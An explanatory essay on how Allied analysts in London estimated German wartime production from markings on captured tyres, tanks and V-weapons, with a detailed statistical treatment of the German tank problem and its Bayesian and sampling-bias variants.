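# Estimating enemy production from serial numbers and captured equipment

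## How did the Allies come to estimate German production from markings?

Serial-number analysis is a way of estimating how many items a producer has made from the numbers, dates and makers' names on a sample of them. American and British analysts in London developed it during the Second World War, starting with tyres from German aircraft shot down over Britain and ending with the V-2 rocket. Statisticians have since simplified one part of it into a textbook exercise, the German tank problem, in which tanks are numbered from 1 upwards and the task is to estimate how many exist after seeing only a few. The wartime work was much messier than this exercise. In principle, the same reasoning applies to any producer that numbers its goods in order and keeps its output secret, including makers of AI chips.

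*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) is the fullest account, written by two of the people involved. They were describing their own success, which is a reason for some care, but they had German production statistics when they wrote and reported their inaccurate estimates as well as their accurate ones.

### What the Allies needed to know

Allied commanders wanted to know how many weapons of each type Germany had so they could time the invasions and plan the fighting that would follow. The bombing campaign required much more detail. Before attacking an industry, planners had to know which of its products were essential to the German army, where its plants were, and how much each plant made. They also had to judge whether other factories could take over the work, how fast a damaged industry would recover, and how long finished products took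 to reach the army. If delivery was slow, goods already in transit could supply the army for months after a factory was destroyed.

Very little of this was available in 1942. The economist W. W. Rostow arrived in London that September with the first members of the Enemy Objectives Unit, a small group that helped the American air forces choose targets. According to Rostow's *Waging Economic Warfare From London*, the United States had committed itself to a huge programme of precision bombing without working out how to select targets or what intelligence it would need. The unit spent its first months working on about 285 reports on individual German plants, and visited the most similar British plants to see where a factory was most vulnerable.

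Conventional intelligence could not supply reliable production figures. Analysts projected from pre-war output, or estimated the size of the German army and calculated what equipment it should need. For individual plants, they had agents' reports and prisoner interrogations. Ruggles and Brodie recall that these contradicted each other so much that one could find support for any output figure. The analyst then chose whatever figure seemed reasonable.

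### What German factories put on their goods

Meanwhile the equipment itself carried a great deal of information. German manufacturers labelled main assemblies and small components alike, either directly on the metal or rubber or on an attached nameplate. Ruggles and Brodie sort these markings into four kinds:

- the name and location of the maker, which on tanks gave way to a three-letter code after 1940;
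- the date of manufacture, sometimes in plain figures and sometimes in code;
- a serial number, given to one item and usually following the order of production;
- miscellaneous marks, such as trade marks, casting numbers and the numbers of the moulds that shaped the tyres.

Few items carried all four in full. For instance, a tank chassis showed only the year of assembly, while every round of ammunition showed the exact day.

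German factories had practical reasons for marking equipment. When a part failed in the field, its markings could be used to trace the plant that had made it, and the plant could correct the fault. Repair depots needed to know which version of a tank they had before ordering spare parts, and the army's parts catalogues identified versions by their range of chassis numbers. The date codes on tyres had a commercial origin, since they let the manufacturer and dealer, but not the customer, tell how old a tyre was. Germany could not have stopped marking its equipment without making its own maintenance harder.

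### Two thousand tyres

British specialists on the German rubber industry were the first to collect these markings in quantity. Working with the Ministry of Economic Warfare, which studied the enemy's economy, they noted the markings on about 2,000 tyres. Some of the tyres came from aircraft shot down over Britain and the rest from supply dumps that the Allies had captured in North Africa. The British also studied the rubber itself. *German Tank Rubber Analysis* (1943), in the US War Department bulletin *Tactical and Technical Trends*, gives the findings of British engineers who had analysed natural and artificial rubber from German Panzer III tanks.

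The British used the tyre markings mainly to find out which firms made tyres, since each tyre bore its maker's name in plain letters. Each also bore a serial number and a two-letter date code, and when the specialists sorted the tyres by maker, they could clearly see that the numbers followed a system. Nobody yet knew whether that system could be used to produce reliable production figures. The British had made some attempts before running short of staff, and they agreed to let a few American analysts work on the data.

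Those Americans belonged to the Economic Warfare Division of the US Embassy in London, an intelligence office that dealt directly with its British counterparts. It had analysts on loan from the Office of Strategic Services (OSS, the American wartime intelligence agency), the Foreign Economic Administration and the State Department. Rostow's unit was formally part of the same division, but it let in only the ambassador and a few air force officers.

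The analysts broke the date codes, worked out how each firm numbered its tyres, and issued a report in October 1943. Five manufacturers accounted for more than 70 per cent of German production. About 1,400 of the 2,000 tyres came from these five, which was enough to calculate each firm's output for nearly every month from 1939 to the middle of 1943. For two other firms, which together accounted for a tenth of production, the analysts could determine output for only scattered months. They estimated the last four firms' output in round figures. Allied bombers hit one of the plants while the analysts were preparing the report, and the plant's monthly figures from before and after the raid provided a check on the damage.

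### Who did it, and when it started

Later accounts tend to credit this work to one man and mention only one weapon. *Nancy and Richard Ruggles*, a profile by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, says Richard Ruggles figured out how to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. It also misnames the OSS. SNAC's archival biography, *Ruggles, Richard, 1916-2001*, does mention tyres.

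Ruggles was certainly central to this work. He finished a Harvard doctorate in economics in 1942 and joined the OSS. According to his short memoir, reprinted in Economics in the Rear-view Mirror's *Harvard. Three generations of Economics Ph.D.’s. The Ruggles Dynasty*, he was in London in 1943, continental Europe in 1944 and Japan at the end of the war. Henry Brodie, his co-author, was at the State Department when their article came out.

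A third person linked to the work is Sidney Alexander. According to Bigg (2025), in *Sidney Stuart Alexander (1916–2005)*, he graduated from Harvard in 1936, spent a year studying in Cambridge with John Maynard Keynes, and worked for the OSS during the war. *The Contribution of Economists to Military Intelligence During World War II* (Guglielmo, 2008) lists among its archival sources a letter titled "Story of the Serial Numbers Analysis", which Alexander wrote to a Lieutenant Colonel Preston E. James on 26 May 1945, less than three weeks after the German surrender. He presumably took part in the analysis or followed it closely, though it is hard to say how large his role was.

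The starting date is also uncertain. Ruggles and Brodie put it in early 1943, and more recent accounts repeat the year. But Guglielmo lists an OSS study from some weeks earlier, "Captured German Tires", number 544 of the Research and Analysis Branch, dated 9 December 1942. The title doesn't show whether the study tried to estimate production or only described the tyres and their makers. Early 1943 still seems right for the start of sustained work at the Embassy, but the idea itself is probably a little older and at least partly British.

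### From tyres to rockets

Tanks came next. Most of the roughly 1,200 chassis numbers behind the first tank report came from documents. Troops in North Africa had captured tank log books, which gave the chassis and engine numbers and the date of manufacture. Documents from divisional headquarters listed the tanks that particular units held. Repair depots had recorded every tank they repaired, and an analyst could get more numbers from one depot's ledger in an afternoon than a field team could collect from wrecks in weeks. Some numbers did come from men inspecting vehicles in North Africa, and a few German tanks had reached Britain and the United States for closer study. The popular account is less accurate about tanks than about the earlier work. Ruggles's obituary from Yale, where he later taught, says he worked from photographs of serial numbers on captured or destroyed tanks, and Economics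 in the Rear-view Mirror reprints it.

The same was true of motor vehicles. The April 1944 report on them used about 4,000 cases, three quarters of them from captured documents, and covered an industry of nearly 50 makers and more than 70 models.

How far the analysts went with each kind of equipment depended on what the military wanted to know. Nobody seriously considered bombing the German gun industry as a whole, so the analysts estimated production of only a few types of gun. Prisoners and front-line reports suggested that the Germans were running short of ammunition, in which case some part of the ammunition industry might make a good target. Each round was marked with its day of assembly, so the analysts could test this by measuring the pipeline time between manufacture and appearance at the front. A short pipeline time would have meant that the army was firing shells almost as fast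 as the factories made them, but it was comfortably long for all but a few types. The shortages were local and came from transport problems, and the planners dropped ammunition as a target.

Aircraft were off limits because the British Air Ministry had earlier secured responsibility for all estimates of aircraft production. The Embassy's figures for aircraft tyres were still useful as a cross-check on the Ministry's estimates.

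The analysts began studying markings from V-1 flying bombs as soon as the first ones fell on London, and then turned to the V-2 rocket. Few V-2s left legible markings, so the first V-2 study had seven cases and the most complete had 25.

### How the markings reached London

Markings were hard to obtain. Allied Force Headquarters' *Captured Material in North Africa* (1943) reports that, as of March that year, fighting units lacked the technical knowledge to decide what was worth sending back and were usually too busy to arrange it. Collection was harder still in Tunisia because most captured equipment went straight to the French.

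At first the people who recorded markings wrote down more or less whatever they saw, so they spent time on useless markings and missed valuable ones. After the first work on tanks, the analysts drew up a form for each type of equipment, with spaces for the forty to fifty groups of markings that mattered. They sent it out with a manual that showed a photograph of each marking, so that different field teams would record the same things in the same way. The V-1 form listed more than 100 markings. In London the results went into card files and onto charts, where a new number that contradicted or extended an earlier estimate stood out at once. The tyre collection, which had begun as a by-product of someone else's work, grew from 2,000 cases to more than 11,000 by July 1944. By then monthly figures covered 98 per cent of the industry.

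A V-2 that came down in Sweden, long before the first launch against England, shows how the card files could be used. The wreckage was flown to England, where the Embassy's staff found over 200 sets of markings on it but hardly any makers' names. The venturi, the opening for the jet, had one very small inspector's stamp, number 109. The file arranged by inspector listed the same stamp on certain heavy shells with the maker's code "aux". The file arranged by maker listed a large amount of other "aux" ammunition, with several more inspectors' stamps. Some of those stamps also appeared beside an older symbol, "P*", from the years before makers used codes. "P*" had once been the only producer of certain special types of ammunition, which identified it as the firm of Polte in Magdeburg. Ruggles and Brodie say that evidence found after the war proved the deduction right.

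### From a sample to a total

Estimating production takes a different kind of inference from investigating a single part. Analysts start with a sample, which is the set of items whose markings they have seen. From it they make an estimate, or reasoned guess, of the total number of items the factory made.

Without serial numbers, a sample of 2,000 tyres would have proved only that Germany had made at least 2,000. A serial number shows an item's place in the order of production, so even one can indicate a much larger total. If a firm numbered its tyres from 1 without gaps, a tyre numbered 50,000 would be evidence of 49,999 others. With dates, analysts could also estimate the rate of production. If the firm's tyres were numbered around 50,000 at the start of January and around 70,000 at the start of March, it made about 20,000 in those two months. The first tyre study could therefore use a sample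 of only about 0.3 per cent of German production. When the analysts took a month for which they had many tyres and recalculated the estimate from a random fraction of them, the result hardly changed.

One condition for this inference is that the numbers run without gaps, or that the analyst can allow for the gaps. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) notes that gearbox numbers on German tanks formed an unbroken sequence, but chassis numbers came in separate blocks for different models.

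The sample should also be representative, but the tyre sample had too many aircraft tyres. They made up almost 60 per cent of it but only 15 per cent of production, because so many had come off aircraft shot down over England. This mattered most for the four smallest firms, whose output the analysts judged from their share of the sample. Only three German firms made aircraft tyres, so the analysts could treat aircraft and truck tyres as two samples. They then found that each large maker's share of the sampled tyres matched its share of production calculated from the serial numbers.

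If the numbering started at 1, at least as many items must exist as the highest number in the sample. The total is usually larger, because the newest item captured is rarely the newest item made. The analyst can use the spacing of the captured numbers to judge how much to add. The wider the gaps, the further the true end of the series is likely to be above the highest captured number. According to *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026), if the numbering is continuous and the captures are random, only the highest number in the sample and the number of items in it matter for estimating the total.

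## How can a few serial numbers reveal a total?

Suppose a factory has numbered its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on without gaps, and the Allies have captured four of them, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. How many tanks has the factory made? Statisticians write N for the unknown total, k for the number of tanks captured (here 4) and m for the sample maximum, the highest serial number among them (here 60). They also assume that every tank was equally likely to be captured.

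This simplified version of the problem dates from after the war, though the question itself was around by 1942. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* reports that the mathematicians Alan Turing and Andrew Gleason discussed in a Washington restaurant that year how to estimate the number of taxis in a town from a few licence numbers. The general formulas for serial numbers come from two articles that the American statistician Leo Goodman published in 1952 and 1954. Goodman took the subject from Ruggles and Brodie's account.

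### Why the highest number is too low on average

The obvious first guess is 60. There must be at least 60 tanks, and 60 is also the total that makes these four captures most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate. If the factory had made 60 tanks, any particular set of four would have had one chance in 487,635 of being the captured set. With 74 tanks, the chance falls to one in 1,150,626.

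The trouble is that 60 can be too low but never too high, so the errors can't average out to zero.

Suppose a factory has made five tanks, numbered 1 to 5, and the Allies have captured two. Of the ten possible pairs, one has 2 as its highest number, two have 3, three have 4 and four have 5. The highest number is therefore 4 on average, one less than the true total.

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the general result in two steps. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways of choosing b things from a. There are C(N, k) possible samples of k tanks. If the highest number in the sample is m, the other k − 1 tanks must come from the m − 1 tanks below it, so the chance of getting m as the highest number is

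C(m − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k).

To find the average, multiply each possible m by its chance and add up the results from m = k to m = N. Two standard identities make the sum short. First, m × C(m − 1, k − 1) equals k × C(m, k). Second, adding up C(m, k) from m = k to m = N gives C(N + 1, k + 1). The expected value of the highest number is therefore

k × C(N + 1, k + 1) / C(N, k) = k(N + 1)/(k + 1).

For five tanks and two captures, this gives 2 × 6/3 = 4, as before. For four captures, the highest number averages 4/5 × (N + 1).

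### From the highest number to an estimate

The estimator comes from running this formula backwards. Put the observed m in place of its expected value, solve for N, and the result is

estimate of N = m + m/k − 1.

For the four captured tanks, the formula gives an estimate of 60 + 15 − 1 = 74. If the factory had made 74 tanks, the highest of four captured serial numbers would average exactly 60.

This estimator is unbiased, though single estimates can be far from the true total. In the five-tank case, it gives 2, 3.5, 5 or 6.5 depending on which pair the Allies capture, and these estimates average 5 when weighted by how often each occurs.

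Averaging the gaps in the captured serial numbers also gives 74, without any algebra. The Allies have not seen 56 of the numbers below 60: 18 below 19, 20 between 19 and 40, one between 40 and 42, and 17 between 42 and 60. These four gaps have an average length of 14. A fifth gap, of unknown length, lies above 60. Since the captures were random, this gap should be as long as the others on average, so the best guess for its length is also 14, and the estimated total is 60 + 14 = 74.

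The wartime analysts already reasoned this way. In their study of Panther tank wheels, Ruggles and Brodie took a firm's highest mould number, 77, added the average gap of about 3, and concluded that the firm had about 80 moulds. They print no general formula, but Goodman's gives 79.85 for the roughly 20 numbers they had.

### What the other three numbers are good for

The formula can ignore 19, 40 and 42 because they give no further evidence about the total once the highest number is known to be 60. They are a random choice of three from the 59 numbers below 60, and each of the 32,509 possible choices is equally likely whether the factory made 60 tanks or 6,000. Miller, Sharma and Yang prove this formally in *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories*. They also show that, among all unbiased estimators, the one based on m and k has the smallest variance (the average squared error).

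Some estimators use the other numbers too, but they perform worse. One doubles the average of the captured numbers and subtracts 1, since the average of 1 to N is (N + 1)/2. For the four tanks it gives a plausible 79.5, but Caminati (2023) notes in *Serial number analysis* that this rule can produce a total below the highest number already seen. If the captured numbers were 5, 8, 12 and 60, it would give 41.5. Its variance with four captures is also twice that of Goodman's estimator.

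Using the second-highest number as well as the highest does not improve the estimate. *Generalizing the German Tank Problem* (Lee and Miller, 2022) applied a technique from finance for combining investments to reduce risk. It tested weighted averages of estimates based on different captured tanks and found that the estimate based on the highest number alone did best.

The estimate depends on the captures being random. O'Neill (2022) points out in *The Distribution of Order Statistics Under Sampling Without Replacement* that an analyst who doubts this can check it using the whole sample, including the lower numbers. If the captured numbers had been 57, 58, 59 and 60, the formula would still give 74, but nobody should believe that estimate, because a random sample is unlikely to contain four consecutive numbers.

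### How far off the estimate can be

The variance of the estimator is

(N − k)(N + 1) / (k(k + 2)).

N is unknown, so the analyst uses the estimate in its place. With N = 74 and k = 4, the variance is 218.75. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 15 tanks, which is a rough measure of the typical error.

When the sample is a small part of the total, the standard deviation is close to N/k, so doubling the sample roughly halves the error. For most averages, including the doubled average above, halving the error takes four times as much data.

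*Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2018) considers a sample that grows in proportion to the total. The error then settles at a fixed number of items. If the Allies capture one tank in ten, the standard deviation is between nine and ten tanks whether the factory has made a thousand or a million. For a single unbroken series sampled at 0.3 per cent, the share in the first tyre study, the standard deviation would be about 330 tyres.

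The errors are also lopsided. With 74 tanks and four captures, the estimate can never exceed 91.5, but an unlucky sample could put it as low as 4. "74, give or take 15" doesn't show this imbalance, and a commander would mostly want to know how large the total might be.

Höhle and Held (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Size of a Population*, give Goodman's exact rule for an upper bound. Keep raising the supposed total until a highest number of 60 or less would be too surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. With 125 tanks, the chance that all four captured numbers are 60 or below is

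(60 × 59 × 58 × 57) / (125 × 124 × 123 × 122) = 5.03 per cent.

With 126 tanks it drops to 4.87 per cent, so the 95 per cent range runs from 60 to 125. If analysts used this method repeatedly, at least 95 per cent of their ranges would contain the true total. For quick work, *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026) gives a rule that amounts to multiplying m by the k-th root of 20. The rule is exact for continuous measurements and close enough for serial numbers. Here it gives an upper limit of 127.

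The range narrows quickly as the sample grows. The table keeps the highest number at 60 and changes only the number of tanks captured.

| Tanks captured (k) | Estimate of N | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 119 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 89 | 266 |
| 4 | 74 | 125 |
| 10 | 65 | 79 |
| 20 | 62 | 68 |

One tank's serial number is nearly useless for estimating the total, and most of the improvement comes from the next few numbers. Under the textbook assumptions, with the seven cases in the first V-2 study, the total could be up to 53 per cent above the highest number seen. The 25 cases in the most complete study would reduce that margin to 13 per cent.

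### The Bayesian answer

The upper bound of 125 does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the total is 125 tanks or fewer. To calculate that probability, an analyst has to start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible total before any tanks are seen. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the captured serial numbers to give the posterior, the updated probability of each total.

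The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats every total as equally plausible. Höhle and Held show that the posterior probability of a total N is then

((k − 1)/m) × C(m, k)/C(N, k), for every N from m upwards.

For the four tanks, the most probable total is 60, with a probability of 5 per cent. The probability falls slowly as the total rises above 60. The median is about 74.5, because the total is almost as likely to be 74 or less as 75 or more. A long tail of large totals pulls the mean up to (k − 1)(m − 1)/(k − 2) = 88.5, and the standard deviation is about 50.

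So the median matches Goodman's estimate, but the mean is a good deal higher. Under the flat prior, the upper bound that covers 95 per cent of the probability is 159 tanks, compared with an upper bound of 125 by Goodman's rule.

Much of this comes from the flat prior, which makes a total between 1,000 and 2,000 ten times as plausible in advance as one between 100 and 200, simply because that range contains ten times as many numbers. A prior proportional to 1/N gives both ranges about the same weight, and it lowers the mean to about 79 and the 95 per cent bound to about 124. If the analyst instead keeps the flat prior but is certain that the factory could not have made more than 100 tanks, the mean is 73.

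A flat prior does not work with only one captured tank. The posterior probability of each total N would have to be proportional to 1/N, but for a tank numbered 60 the sum 1/60 + 1/61 + 1/62 + … grows without limit, so the probabilities cannot be scaled to add up to 1, and there is no finite mean or median. Capping the total makes the sum finite, but the cap then largely determines the answer. The mean is about 333 if the cap is 1,000, about 1,940 if it is 10,000 and about 13,460 if it is 100,000. With two tanks, the higher numbered 60, the median is 118, but the mean is still infinite. A finite mean requires at least three tanks, and a finite standard deviation requires at least four.

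Capturing even a few more tanks makes the choice of prior much less important. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* works through a simulated case in which three of 20 tanks, numbered 3, 14 and 15, have been captured. With a flat prior capped at 35, the median is 19 and the most probable 80 per cent of the distribution runs from 15 to 25. Doubling the cap to 70 moves the median only to 20 and the top of the range to 29. After nine further captures, the range shrinks to 19 and 20.

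A larger example comes from the Munster Bank, an Irish bank that collapsed in 1885. Höhle and Held use 48 surviving account numbers, the highest of which is 1,812, to estimate how many customers its head office in Cork had. Goodman's estimator gives 1,849 and the flat prior gives a mean of 1,850. They then imagine a former employee who remembers a figure of around 2,000. A prior based on that recollection raises the mean to 1,852.

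### When the first number is unknown

So far the numbering has started at 1. If it started at 1,001 and the analyst knew this, subtracting 1,000 from every number would restore the original problem. If the starting point is unknown, the highest number no longer has a fixed point to measure from, and the analyst has to use the spread d, the highest number minus the lowest. Goodman's estimator for this case is

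estimate of N = d(k + 1)/(k − 1) − 1.

The k captured numbers divide the series into k + 1 stretches of equal average length, and k − 1 of these lie between the lowest and highest captured numbers. Multiplying the spread between those two numbers by (k + 1)/(k − 1) therefore accounts for the two stretches at the ends. For the four tanks, the spread is 41 and the estimate is 41 × 5/3 − 1, or about 67.3. Goodman published this formula in 1952. Clark and colleagues derived it again in 2021 and said that they had not found it in print.

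Miller and colleagues show that not knowing the first serial number multiplies the variance of the estimated total by 2k/(k − 1), where k is the number of captures, so the variance always more than doubles. With 74 tanks and four captures, the standard deviation rises from about 15 to about 24.

Goodman tried the formula on furniture at the University of Chicago, which had put serial numbers on the desks, bookcases and other equipment of its Division of Social Sciences. He noted the numbers on 31 pieces. The lowest was 83 and the highest 2,787, so the spread was 2,704. The formula gives an estimate of 2,883.3, though in the 1954 article Goodman left out the final − 1 and reported 2,884.31. His secretary found a record of the true total, 2,885.

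The estimate is impressively close, but also lucky. For a sample of 31 from a series of that length, the estimator has a standard deviation of about 129, so an error of two should be very rare, and an error of 100 would still have been respectable.

Goodman also tested whether the 31 numbers looked like a random sample. The test takes the lowest and highest numbers as fixed and measures how evenly the 29 in between are spread. At each point in the series, the number of these 29 that lie below it is compared with the number expected if the spacing were perfectly even. The largest difference in Goodman's sample, as a share of the 29, was 0.16. Random samples show a difference at least that large about 32 per cent of the time, so there was no reason for suspicion. Goodman suggested rejecting a sample of this size only when the difference reached 8/29, or about 0.28, which happens in about 2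 per cent of random samples.

Only 33 of 100 bad samples failed the test in a simulation described in the web article *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis*, which works through Goodman's 1954 paper. Each sample had 31 numbers, drawn mostly from the low end of the series using a bell curve centred on 500. The estimates averaged 1,534, little more than half the true total of 2,885.

The test offers weak protection, and it cannot detect some bias at all because it checks only how the numbers are spread between the lowest and highest in the sample. If the newest 500 items were locked in a warehouse and the rest were sampled at random, the sample would look even, but the estimate would be about 500 too low.

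### Four conditions

Miller and colleagues list the textbook assumptions as consecutive numbers, a first number of 1, and an equal chance of capture for every tank. For use outside the textbook, it helps to loosen the first two and add a condition about what the numbers are attached to:

1. The producer issues labels in order.
2. The analyst knows where the numbering starts and where it has gaps.
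3. An item's chance of being seen does not depend on its label.
4. Each label stands for one unit of the thing being counted.

When serial numbers run in order, four of them are enough for a rough estimate of the total, however large it is. If a producer instead picks labels at random from a wide range, the highest label reflects the range and not the number of items. Without order, a label can only show whether two sightings are of the same item. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) describes how an analyst can then sample until some item turns up twice. This takes roughly the square root of the total, or about a thousand sightings for a million items. It also requires that an item can be seen more than once, so it is poorly suited to captured tanks.

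An unknown starting number makes the estimate less precise, but unknown gaps in the numbering can distort it far more. Miller and colleagues give the example of two factories of equal size, with a stretch of unused numbers between their series, and four captured tanks numbered 5, 22, 114 and 124. If the unused stretch is 100 numbers long, all four tanks must come from the first factory, because no two neighbouring numbers in the sample are far enough apart to fall on either side of it. The first factory has then made around 150 tanks, and the two together around 300. If the stretch is 75 numbers long, the last two tanks probably come from the second factory, each factory has made around 30, and the total is around 60, a fifth of the first estimate. German tank chassis posed a similar problem because their makers often used only part of each block of numbers.

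The estimate assumes random sampling, in which every tank has an equal chance of being seen. O'Neill calls this assumption "tenuous" for the tanks of the Second World War, because the Allies obtained them at irregular times and in complicated circumstances. How much any resulting bias matters depends on its direction.

Suppose a factory has made 1,000 tanks and recent ones are more likely to be captured, with the chance rising in proportion to the serial number. Tank 800 is then twice as likely to be captured as tank 400. With four captures, Goodman's estimator now averages about 1,110, or 11 per cent too high. With 20 captures it averages about 1,020. The error is small because the estimate depends on the highest captured number, which this bias moves closer to the true total. Lee and Miller work out the mathematics for a different problem, in which each observation is a pair of random numbers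 and only the largest number matters. The same mathematics applies here because each captured tank counts as two. Four captures therefore count as eight, and an analyst who knew about the bias would scale the highest number up by an eighth instead of a quarter. If the highest number were 60, the estimate would be about 67 instead of 74.

If the bias is reversed, so that the chance of capture is highest for the oldest tanks and falls steadily to almost nothing for the newest, the average estimate drops to about 740 with four captures and is only about 845 with 20. A bias against recent items distorts the estimate more than a bias towards them, and it takes a much larger sample to overcome.

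This is also the more likely bias in wartime, because new equipment takes time to reach the front. If a factory makes 20 tanks a month and each takes three months to arrive, about 60 tanks are always still on their way, and capturing more tanks at the front won't reveal them. The analyst is therefore estimating how many tanks had left the factory three months earlier. That is still useful if the analyst knows the delay and can date the estimate accordingly.

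Even a perfect estimate counts only the items that carry the numbers. The gearbox numbers on German tanks, for example, also covered replacement gearboxes. If a fifth of the gearboxes in a series went to repair depots, an estimate of 74 gearboxes would mean about 59 tanks. The count also covers everything the factory has ever made, including tanks that have since been destroyed, so it measures production and not the army's current strength. And parts do not always become finished weapons. Ruggles and Brodie's colleagues estimated V-1 flying bomb output from the numbers on components, and could not understand during the war why it was rising so much faster than the rate of launches. The factories had made the components but were short of the sheet metal to assemble them into bombs.

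## How did the analysts read numbers that did not run in one sequence?

The formulas for the German tank problem need a series of numbers without large gaps, and few German weapons had one. The Panther, a medium tank which the Allies also called the Mark V and which entered production in 1943, is an extreme case. An enthusiast's list, *Panther production volumes and chassis numbers (Fgst.Nr.)*, has ten separate series. The four makers of the earliest model started at 210001, 211001, 212001 and 213001. For later models, the factories mostly started new series at various points between 120301 and 158101. Anyone who pooled a large sample of these numbers and applied Goodman's formula for an unknown starting point would have estimated more than 90,000 Panthers, although Germany built only about 6,000.

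So the analysts had to work out how each industry numbered its goods before they could estimate anything. Most of what Ruggles and Brodie describe is this work.

### Two letters for a date

Tyres were a fairly easy place to start. Each firm had its own series of serial numbers, and every tyre had a two-letter date code. The analysts guessed that one letter stood for the month and the other for the year. If so, a large enough sample would show twelve letters in the month position but only three to six in the year position.

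Next they needed the order of the month letters. They took a firm's tyres with the same year letter and sorted them by serial number. If the numbers rose steadily through the year, all the January tyres came before the February tyres, and the month letters appeared in calendar order. This took a good many tyres. For firms with fewer, the analysts looked for a word or a simple pattern that would fit the letters they had. Ruggles and Brodie give four solutions:

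| Firm | Month letters, January to December | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dunlop | T I E B R A P O L N U D | "Dunlop Arbeit" spelled backwards |
| Fulda | F U L D A M U N S T E R | Firm and city |
| Phoenix | F O N I X H A M B U R G | Firm and city |
| Semperit | A B C D E F G H I J K L | Alphabet |

"Arbeit" is German for "work". In Fulda's code, U stands for both February and July. The July letter comes from the city name Münster, so it was presumably Ü. Even without the dots, analysts could have told from a tyre's serial number which half of the year it came from.

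Continental, the largest tyre company, was harder to analyse. The twelve letters it used to mark the months were those of Braunschweig, a German city, but they came out in a jumbled order when the analysts sorted the tyres by serial number. Continental might have numbered its tyres continuously and scrambled the word, but the analysts found this hard to believe because dealers would then have needed a code book to read the date. The alternative was that the letters followed the months in the order of the word, forwards or backwards, and that Continental gave each month its own band of serial numbers, with the bands out of calendar order.

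The choice between continuous numbering and separate bands affected the estimates. In continuous numbering, one month's tyre numbers end where the next month's begin. If the analysts had chosen separate bands, they would have had to find both ends of every month's band, and they would have assigned most of the output to different months.

The analysts settled whether the tyres were numbered continuously by comparing the gaps between serial numbers in the sample. Suppose a firm makes 20,000 tyres a month and the sample contains 40 from each month. Neighbouring numbers in the sample are then about 500 apart on average. If the firm had reserved 30,000 numbers for each month, the gap between the last sampled tyre of one month and the first of the next would typically be over 10,000. If it had numbered its tyres continuously, that gap would be about 500. Once the analysts had enough Continental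 tyres, they compared standard deviations and found that the gaps between months varied no more than the gaps within them. They concluded that the tyres ran in one continuous series and that the anagram was real.

Comparing standard deviations would miss unused stretches of equal length. But Continental's monthly output varied, so fixed-size bands would have left unused stretches of different lengths.

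The analysts needed outside evidence to match the year letters to years. They knew that some tyre sizes, especially for aircraft, were new, and some tyres seemed to be original equipment on vehicles or aircraft that had their own dates. At some firms, they could identify 1939 because production fell sharply when the factory switched to military tyres. Once they had matched one firm's letters to years, they could often do the same for another firm from how its tyres were spread over the letters.

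After that, calculating monthly output was mostly subtraction. Suppose the highest January number in the sample is 48,900 and the lowest February number is 49,300, while the highest February number is 69,800 and the lowest March number is 70,200. February's output must be between 20,501 and 21,299 tyres. With a handful of tyres per month in the sample, the range would be several thousand wide, which is probably why the first report had only scattered months for some of the smaller firms. If the analyst puts the end of January too late, January's figure is too high and February's is too low by the same amount, so errors of this kind tend to cancel out in the total for the two months.

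### Half-empty hundreds

All the firms that built a given type of tank shared one series of chassis numbers. Mark I tanks had numbers up to 20,000, Mark II tanks from 20,000 to 30,000, and so on. The analysts had about 1,200 chassis numbers, mostly from captured log books, unit lists and repair records. When they sorted these, they found that some central authority had given each firm one or more blocks of numbers within the series, and that the firms had not always used all of their numbers.

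The analysts also noticed that two models of the same tank never had numbers in the same block of a hundred. This was convenient for the parts catalogues, but whenever a firm changed models, as German firms constantly did, it moved to a new block and left the rest of the old one unused.

The analysts measured these gaps using the last two digits of the chassis numbers. Firms filled each hundred from the bottom. If they always filled their hundreds completely, a captured tank's number would be as likely to end in 90 as in 10. If they often stopped early, low endings would be more common, which is what the analysts found.

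| Last two digits | Mark I | Mark II | Mark III | Mark IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00–25 | 37% | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| 26–50 | 28% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| 51–75 | 17% | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| 76–100 | 18% | 10% | 20% | 11% |

Ruggles and Brodie say that calculating the share of numbers in use from these figures was relatively simple, but they don't print the calculation. A reader can reconstruct it for the Mark II by assuming that firms always used the first 25 numbers of a hundred. Those 25 numbers account for 42 per cent of the tanks, so the average hundred contained 25/0.42, or about 60 tanks. If the captured numbers fell in 30 different hundreds, the estimate would be about 1,800 tanks, rather than the 3,000 there would be if every number had been used. The same method, applied to whichever quarter of the hundred was fullest, gives a share in use of about 68 per cent for the Mark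 I and 83 per cent for the Mark III and Mark IV.

The table was also a check on the sample. Since firms filled each hundred from the bottom, no quarter should contain more tanks than the quarter below it. The only exceptions, for the Mark I and the Mark IV, are differences of one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

Tank Archives' *Pz.Kpfw.II Ausf. c-C* (2017), a history of the most common Mark II models, lists the ranges of chassis numbers that each firm received, which lets us test the reconstruction. The ranges contain 1,033 tanks and run from 21101 to 26635, a span of more than 5,500 numbers, but they fall in only 20 hundreds. Most of the unused numbers are therefore in hundreds that no firm used. An analyst could leave these hundreds out because no captured tank had a number in them.

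The ranges cover 52 per cent of the numbers in the 20 hundreds, compared with the reconstructed estimate of 60 per cent. The quarters, from lowest to highest, contain 44, 27, 18 and 11 per cent of the tanks, close to the 42, 33, 15 and 10 per cent in the wartime sample. The match is not a strict test, since the Mark II series also included other models. The total of 1,033 may also be slightly too high, because it includes all 35 numbers for the Breslau firm FAMO, which apparently finished only 11 of these tanks.

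The reconstruction's main weakness is its assumption that firms always used the first 25 numbers in each hundred. In five of the 20 hundreds, they stopped earlier. Alkett, a firm near Berlin, used only 15 numbers from 26401 onwards, and one of Henschel's ranges ran into a new hundred by just two tanks. Even with the last two digits of all 1,033 tanks, the rule would give 57 per cent, so the production estimate would be about a tenth too high. Working from a sample would have partly offset this error. The analysts had about one chassis number for every dozen tanks, so they would usually have missed a hundred that contained only two tanks.

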